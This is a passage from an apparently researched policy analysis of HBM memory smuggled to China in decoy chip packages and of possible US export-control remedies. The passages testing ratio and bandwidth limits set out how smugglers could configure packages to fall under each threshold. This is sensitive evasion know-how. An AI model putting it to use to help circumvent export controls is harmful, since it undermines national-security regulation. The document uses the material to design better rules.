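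The rule now stops only the Singapore designer's package. The packager has to treat it as a controlled AI processor, so it needs a licence to ship the package to Hong Kong or to the designer in Singapore. The packaged-memory exclusion no longer helps, because it removes a package only from the memory entry, and this one is controlled under a processor entry. The designer cannot avoid the licence requirement by showing that the chip performs poorly, unless BIS has already put the designer on the approved list. A licence application would also alert officials to the package, and they might ask why such a weak processor needs six stacks.

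The rules still allow the package from the South Korean designer. The designer counts as authorised until 31 December 2026 if it cooperates with the foundry's reports. If it then applies for approval, it keeps that status for another 180 days. If it never applies, the packager can still attest that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, because South Korea is not among the affected countries. Faraday's 2025 packages, which had a 16-nanometre die and a Taiwanese designer, would have been in much the same position.

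The foundry rule doesn't cover the older-node package. BIS drew the line at 16/14 nanometres because powerful AI processors need modern manufacturing, but a decoy processor doesn't have to be powerful. Combining HBM with an older processor is plausible, since AMD sold a 28-nanometre graphics chip with an early generation of HBM in 2015. HBM3E is much faster, and a processor that couldn't communicate with it properly would make the exporter's claim about the package's dominant function harder to defend. But that claim concerns the memory entry, so weakening it wouldn't bring the package under the foundry rule.

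The presumption is also limited to exports by foundries and packagers, and BIS expected it to matter mainly when a foundry sends chips to a designer or a packager. A design firm that exports finished packages itself must classify them in the ordinary way. If a package contains a weak processor, its classification again depends on what "dominant function" means.

Using a weaker processor makes the smuggler safer under the foundry rule, since it has fewer transistors and the packager can attest to it without hesitation. But it also makes the exclusion riskier to rely on, because it is harder to argue that processing is the package's main purpose.

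Whether the rule disrupts the operation in The Information's report depends on where the design firm is based and who owns it, neither of which is public. If it is a South Korean company with South Korean owners, the rule does not stop it from carrying on as before. The smuggler who runs the firm plans to sell most of his stake next year. If a Chinese company bought the stake and became the firm's ultimate parent, the firm would lose its authorised status and could no longer use the attestations for any 16-nanometre chip.

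### The packaged-memory exclusion

The exclusion does not seem to have changed. BIS's summary of the November rule lists four changes: the control on remote access, the licences for five countries, the narrower ways of rebutting the presumption, and the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule. None concerns the wording of 3A090.c. Morrison Foerster's overview lists the same four, and its only mention of HBM is that the remote-access control doesn't cover it.

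The November rule could have changed the exclusion in the note to 3A090.c without the summaries mentioning it, because the rule amends part 774 of the EAR, which contains the control list, and summaries can omit small amendments. The amended text of the note would show whether it did. But BIS is unlikely to have closed a loophole that had been in the news two weeks earlier without mentioning it, and law firms are even less likely to have missed the change. BIS had kept the exclusion's wording once before, when its January 2025 rule reprinted the note with the same condition about dominant function.

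Memory makers, packagers and anybody else can raise the matter in comments to BIS by 19 January 2027. BIS asked for comments on the rule's revisions and additions, so a comment about an exclusion that the rule didn't change might get little attention. A comment on the foundry provisions could raise the same problem by asking why an approved packager has to count transistors but doesn't have to compare the processor with the memory.

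### The joint statement on Megaspeed

In their joint statement of 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company and Nvidia customer. They said they did not usually comment on ongoing investigations but wanted to correct inaccurate reports after a week of intense publicity.

By their account, the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export control violations. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announces no charges against Megaspeed but includes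 a promise to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

The departments also defended their record, saying that under the Trump administration prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, and that the Commerce Department's penalties in export control cases had risen eighteenfold compared with the Biden administration. The statement gives no amounts for the penalties, so a single large settlement could account for much of the increase. It also doesn't break down the cases by product. It never mentions memory, and its one detailed example concerns Nvidia's chips.

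The Megaspeed case suggests how BIS might investigate the memory trade. BIS could ask Samsung and SK hynix for their sales records, identify small companies that buy a lot of HBM3E, and visit them with the local authorities. The memory makers would have good reason to cooperate because their Chinese plants need American approval for equipment.

The case also shows how slowly such investigations become public. The departments confirmed the details of an investigation begun in 2024 only in November 2026, when publicity forced them to. Even if BIS had started investigating the decoy packages the morning after The Information's story, the public would probably not have known by 6 December, so the absence of an announced case is weak evidence that nobody is investigating.

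A legal difference between the two kinds of case may matter more than time. If an advanced Nvidia chip reaches China without a licence, prosecutors mostly have to prove who sent it and what they knew. With a decoy package, they would first have to show that it needed a licence, and the defendant could cite the text of the exclusion and BIS's silence on its meaning. Evidence that couriers hid the goods, or that everyone involved expected the processors to be thrown away, would help the prosecution, but a prosecutor choosing between the two cases would still have reason to take the Nvidia one.

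### Congress and the Nvidia affair

Congress also focused mostly on Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as the company's chief executive in November after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. He disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he said he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia, and that lawmakers plan to continue investigating.

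Those computers also contain HBM, mounted beside processors that BIS controls without dispute over dominant function. Better enforcement against them would reduce the number of complete AI chips reaching China. It could also raise the price of loose HBM there, since Chinese companies that couldn't get Nvidia's chips would want more of Huawei's, which need the smuggled stacks.

BIS also added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, effective 23 November, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*, a page on a website that summarises government notices. The page gives only a general reason, that the US government sees the companies as risks to national security or foreign policy. Packagers in Southeast Asia reportedly work for the memory smugglers, so the listings may be connected to that smuggling, but they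 could also concern Nvidia servers or something else.

As of 6 December 2026, no prosecution, congressional letter or hearing is known to have dealt with HBM in packages. The search on that date looked for a reply from BIS or the Commerce Department and did not cover court records or committee correspondence, so it could have missed a case or letter that got little coverage. A senator could also have asked about memory on 3 December without the news reports, which were mainly about Huang, mentioning it.

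## Proposals for controlling memory inside packages

In February 2026, nine months before The Information's report, Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula proposed several remedies for memory smuggled in packages in an article for AI Frontiers. Most of the other ideas circulating by December were about Nvidia's processors and would need adapting to memory. A limited search on 6 December 2026 found no public proposals for two of the more obvious changes: official guidance on "dominant function", and a licence requirement for any package with a lot of memory.

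### Guidance on "dominant function"

BIS has not explained what "dominant function" means in the packaged-memory exclusion. It could, for example, publish an answer saying that processing is not the dominant function if the processor can use only a small fraction of the memory's speed.

BIS could do this without Congress or a public comment period, and it has used guidance in a similar way before. When it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it issued guidance that presumed that dealings in certain China-linked AI chips were violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

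The guidance would affect packages bound for China, including Hong Kong. A smuggler could no longer assure a packager or freight company that the rule was open to interpretation, and an honest designer would know what the rule required. But a court might not accept BIS's reading, and a defendant who had shipped before the guidance could argue that even BIS had found the rule unclear.

Guidance based on cost would work badly because memory accounts for about half the production cost of an ordinary AI chip, according to AI Frontiers. A test of whether the memory cost more than the processor would therefore pass some legitimate chips and fail others.

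### Red flags and rewards for informants

Grunewald and Akula want BIS to issue red-flag warnings to chipmakers, packaging and test firms (OSATs) and other vendors about orders of advanced HBM "packaged in ways that allow the memory to be easily removed". The packager is in the best position to notice such orders. Sellers already have to resolve a red flag before they go ahead, so the warnings would apply an existing duty to a specific kind of order.

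That warning fits the 2025 packages better than the ones in The Information's report. SemiAnalysis suspected that the companies in the 2025 case had made their packages easy to take apart. In 2026 many stacks reportedly broke during removal, which suggests the packages were assembled normally. A packager looking only for loose assembly might accept such an order. A red flag for a processor too weak for its memory would suit the later scheme better, though this is an illustration and not part of the AI Frontiers proposal. An honest firm with an unusual chip would have to answer questions but would not need a licence merely because of the red flag.

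The article also asks Congress to reward whistleblowers, as the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced that bill in April 2025. Penalties would pay for the rewards, and informants could report anonymously.

Rewards are well suited to this trade because a packaging engineer or a rival smuggler might know what a processor is for, while a customs officer cannot tell from the box. The smuggler who spoke to The Information said that several competitors used his route, so plenty of people could inform on him. But rewards depend on how much US authorities can collect. They can collect little from a workshop in Shenzhen, so a tip about one might earn nothing, while a tip about a packager with American customers could be valuable.

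### The H20 and the January 2026 rule

US authorities have twice used memory bandwidth to decide how to treat a chip. The first case was the H20, which Nvidia designed for China. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold in one of the tests for controlled processors. Its memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s makes it good at running AI models despite its modest computing power.

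On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed this to investors on 15 April and said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. By Nvidia's account, the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth for connecting to other chips, or a combination of the two. In July Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant licences.

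The hypothetical decoy package described earlier has 7,200 GB/s of memory bandwidth, well above the H20's, so it would have met the description in Nvidia's disclosure. But the government imposed the requirement by notifying the manufacturer. Such a notice binds only the company that receives it, so it would not bind a small design firm unknown to BIS.

The second case is the rule that BIS issued on 13 January 2026. Under it, BIS reviews applications to send an AI chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. One of the rule's other conditions is that shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the quantity shipped to US customers for use in the United States, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review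 Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

This rule is a weaker precedent than its bandwidth figure suggests, because it eased the treatment of chips that already needed a licence. Exceeding 6,500 GB/s does not create a licence requirement. The exporter of a decoy package would claim that the package needs no licence, so it would never be reviewed. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that reopening H200 sales while Congress grew more interested in restricting remote access sent mixed signals about what Washington wanted. Still, the rule shows that BIS can write a limit on total memory bandwidth that exporters can apply.

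### Testing two possible rules

For example, BIS could require a licence for any package above a fixed memory bandwidth, whatever its dominant function. Or it could divide the bandwidth by TPP and require a licence if the ratio is too high, meaning that the package has far more memory than its processor needs.

Three real chips show how such rules might treat legitimate trade. AMD's Alveo U280 is an accelerator card whose chip buyers can configure for jobs such as processing network traffic. NEC's Vector Engine 20A runs scientific simulations, including weather models. The H20 is the example of a mid-range AI chip. The figures for all three come from the manufacturers' specifications. The decoy has six HBM3E stacks of 24 GB each.

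| Chip | HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | HBM capacity (GB) | TPP | Bandwidth ÷ TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy package | 7,200 | 144 | 80 | 90 |
| NEC Vector Engine 20A | 1,530 | 48 | 196 | 7.8 |
| AMD Alveo U280 | 460 | 8 | 196 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4,000 | 96 | 2,368 | 1.7 |

The NEC and AMD chips have the same TPP by coincidence. NEC's performs 3.07 trillion 64-bit operations a second, and AMD's performs 24.5 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

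Dividing memory bandwidth by TPP is fairer to NEC than dividing it by the plain number of operations, because a 64-bit number takes up eight times as much memory as an 8-bit number and TPP accounts for the difference. NEC's chip has 0.50 bytes of memory bandwidth per operation and the decoy has 0.72, so the two look similar on the plain count.

The next table applies three possible limits. It adds a smaller decoy, with one stack beside the same weak processor.

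| Licence needed at or above | Six-stack decoy | One-stack decoy | NEC | AMD | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 GB/s | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 1,000 GB/s | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10 GB/s per unit of TPP | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The January 2026 figure of 6,500 GB/s would be almost useless against smugglers, who could leave out one stack and ship packages with 6,000 GB/s. A limit of 1,000 GB/s would cover even a single stack of HBM3E, but it would also cover the NEC chip and the H20. The ratio distinguishes both decoys from all three real chips.

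It is also fairly easy to evade. A smuggler with one stack per package would need a processor with a TPP just above 120, or 15 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is only 50% more than the original decoy processor. With six stacks, the TPP would have to be just above 720, still less than half of 1,600, the lowest TPP used in any of the US processor tests. The reported price of a stack is high enough that the smuggler could afford the better processor.

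BIS could make evasion harder by lowering the limit to 3. A one-stack package would then need to perform 50 trillion operations a second, and a six-stack package would need a TPP of 2,400, at which it might become a controlled processor. But the NEC chip would need a licence at that limit, and the AMD chip would only narrowly avoid needing one. Any limit low enough to stop every decoy would also catch chips that legitimately need the memory.

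Network processors are an even harder case. Some use HBM to hold data packets on their way through a router, which involves few of the multiplications that TPP counts, so their ratio could be very high for innocent reasons. BIS could catch fewer of them by requiring a licence only for packages that have at least 1,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and also exceed the ratio limit. This would exempt a network processor with one or two stacks of older memory, but not necessarily one with HBM3E, whose maker would then need an exemption or a licence.

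The limit would have to use the stacks' rated speed. The December 2024 rule uses the bandwidth of the packaged device. Under that measure, a smuggler could connect fast memory to a slow interface and declare the lower figure, and the buyer in China would still get the fast memory. A limit on capacity would avoid this problem, because a slow interface does not reduce the capacity of a 24 GB stack. But on its own, a capacity limit low enough to cover one stack would also cover the NEC chip and the H20.

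Of these options, the combined test would do the least harm to legitimate trade. BIS would have to write it into the control list, and designers, packagers and exporters would have to apply it. If BIS kept the destinations that 3A090.c covers, a South Korean designer would not need a licence to sell to a customer in Japan that has no Chinese parent company. The test would mainly burden companies that sell memory-heavy chips to China, and BIS could reduce that burden by approving well-known products in advance.

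### Letters and blacklists

BIS could also act against particular companies, as it did with the H20. For example, it could write to Samsung and SK hynix, telling them they need a licence to sell HBM3E to a named design firm, even within South Korea. A letter is quick, and BIS doesn't have to publish it. It would stop the makers that received it from supplying the named firm, but a smuggler could order through another company. An honest designer named by mistake might lose its memory supply without any public explanation.

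Grunewald and Akula also propose that BIS blacklist companies involved in chip packaging by adding them to the Entity List, as part of a wider effort against the firms that support Huawei. They don't say that the target should be packagers of decoys, although BIS could list those too. Unlike under the present rule, an exporter could not avoid the licence requirement by arguing about dominant function, because BIS can require a licence for anything subject to the EAR that goes to a listed company.

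The difficulty is getting a company listed. US agents inspected the premises of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company in the Nvidia affair, in June 2025, but the Commerce Department had still not listed it by 13 November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bessent says anyone at Nvidia should answer for chips reaching China*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that day that four departments had wanted to list it for months, "But Commerce has the pen" (Ma, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says if Nvidia was a bank*).

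If a customer worth billions of dollars could stay off the Entity List that long, an obscure design firm runs little risk of being added. A smuggler can also avoid the list by setting up a new company. BIS tried to close part of that gap in 2025 by extending the list to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. China responded by restricting exports of rare earths, and in November 2025 BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. Even in force, the rule would not have covered a new company whose owner was not on the list.

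### Tracing the stacks

Nobody is known to have proposed a tracing scheme for HBM in response to the smuggling reports. Congress has been considering one for AI chips in the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that helps verify whether they have been diverted. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows several kinds of mechanism, including location checks over a network and periodic audits at the buyer's site. In November, negotiators were considering the act for the annual defence bill, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

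Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections give a dishonest buyer time to move incriminating goods, and would prefer random ones. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, since the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Nvidia's Jensen Huang promised new tracking technology, according to the headline of Newsis' *젠슨 황, 엔비디아 반도체 中밀수 인정* (2026), which covers his testimony of 3 December.

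Location checks would not help much with decoy processors. A memory stack cannot report its location without a processor to run it, and the workshop that removed the memory would discard any tracking circuit along with the decoy. Audits might work better, because an inspector who visited the supposed buyer of 10,000 server processors and found no servers would have good reason to suspect that the processors had been bought for their memory.

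A paper trail is more practical for memory. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, includes draft regulations for an AI chip notification requirement. BIS could, for example, adapt the idea by requiring makers and distributors to report every sale of HBM3E, then compare those sales with the foundries' reports on processors. It could also extend the stack count in License Exception HBM beyond the packager to the customer who buys the finished chip.

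Such a scheme would catch firms that buy memory but have no real customers for their processors. To evade it, a smuggler would need an accomplice to pose as a customer, and each accomplice could expose the smuggling. Honest designers would have to disclose sales they may regard as confidential, and the memory makers would need a shared format for identifying stacks. The memory makers can keep some of these records voluntarily, but only a legal duty would give BIS the records of all three suppliers.

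### Liability on the model of banking law

Bong Young-shik, a professor at Yonsei University in Seoul, said in an interview on the South Korean channel YTN, published on 22 November 2026, that US officials were discussing whether to make chip companies responsible for illegal exports under rules modelled on banking law. *Yonsei professor says Nvidia case exposes US export control gap* (2026), EconoTimes' summary of the interview, names no official, department or draft. A limited search on 6 December 2026 found neither the interview itself nor an official proposal matching the description.

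Bong may have been referring to remarks by Bessent. On 13 November, Bessent asked, "Did Nvidia know their client", a question from banking compliance. Two days later he said that if Nvidia were a bank, its regulator "would be in there right now" and many of its executives would lose their jobs. He did not propose a law, and by 21 November he was saying that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", as PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports.

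The Justice Department's public position offers the idea even less support. *美 법무, 엔비디아·젠슨 황 수사 부인* (박, 2026) reports that on 2 December, Attorney General Todd Blanche said possible crimes by other companies did not expose the chipmakers to criminal punishment. He was talking about Nvidia, but the same reasoning would apply to Samsung and SK hynix. Officials may have discussed bank-style liability in private, but Bong's account remains unconfirmed.

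Geoffrey Gertz, also of the Center for a New American Security, supports the idea. He said that banks had taken time to build strong compliance systems and that chip export controls needed something similar, according to 정 (2026), *젠슨 황 후폭풍 어디까지*, a Herald Business article that draws on The Washington Post.

US banks must identify their customers, watch for suspicious transactions and report them. Regulators can punish a bank for poor controls without proving that it knew a particular customer was laundering money. If Congress adopted a similar law for chips, a memory maker could be liable for failing to check a design firm's business, even if the maker did not know where the stacks were going. Under the present rules, a maker whose sale within South Korea needed no licence faces liability mainly if it had "knowledge" of the diversion.

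The makers would take export controls more seriously if fines were as large as those banks have paid for breaking sanctions. The French bank BNP Paribas paid about $9 billion in 2014 for breaking US sanctions, and its net profit fell 97 percent. In February 2026, Applied Materials, whose annual profit was more than $10 billion, paid $252 million over illegal exports of chipmaking equipment to China through South Korea. The Commerce Department called this its second-largest export control penalty and has asked Congress to raise the maximum.

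Penalties on that scale would make it harder for the smuggler to open an account with a memory maker, but also for many honest designers. Banks have often closed the accounts of small customers who seemed risky, since checking them cost more than they brought in. A memory maker could drop every small design firm and still sell all it makes. A law that gave makers credit for careful checks would reduce the danger to honest firms, but makers would still decide how much risk a small customer was worth.

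### BIS's staff, Seoul and Taipei

Most of these options would give BIS more paperwork to review. AI Frontiers described BIS's enforcement as severely under-resourced and urged Congress to grant the $303 million that the president had requested for the agency, 60 percent more than it had, which implies an existing budget of about $190 million. Requiring a report on every sale of HBM3E would be a poor use of those limited resources if nobody compared the reports. A numerical limit would take less of the agency's time, because exporters could do most of the calculations themselves and BIS would see only the applications.

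Much of the packaging takes place in South Korea and Taiwan, where BIS also needs the local authorities' help to inspect a packager or question its staff. Washington could press Seoul through the Korean companies' need for American equipment approvals. The title of Lee (2026), *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, points to the limits of that pressure. SK hynix is considering investing about $45 billion in New York, which gives Washington a reason not to antagonise it. Rules that the makers could apply to their own sales would be easier to introduce than inspections that Seoul or Taipei had to approve.

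### Whether enforcement should come first

Several critics of US policy care more about enforcement than about new rules. Edward Fishman, a former State Department sanctions official, expects Congress to pass more export control laws but says the Justice and Commerce departments must ultimately enforce them, according to 정. *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), a press release from the Senate Banking Committee's Democrats, says Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded information in July 2026 about the administration's failure to enforce its AI chip controls. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member wanted officials to enforce an existing rule on how chipmakers check their customers.

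Their argument is strong for Nvidia's AI chips, which plainly need a licence for China. It is also strong for memory if an exporter knows the package is for Huawei, because the restrictions on Huawei apply regardless of what the package does. In both cases BIS needs investigators and evidence, and a new definition would add little.

When the final buyer of a decoy package is unknown, the wording of the rules matters more, because even a much larger BIS would have to show that the package needed a licence. Guidance on dominant function would be the quickest way to make that easier. BIS could enforce the existing rules against Huawei's suppliers while it worked out a numerical test.
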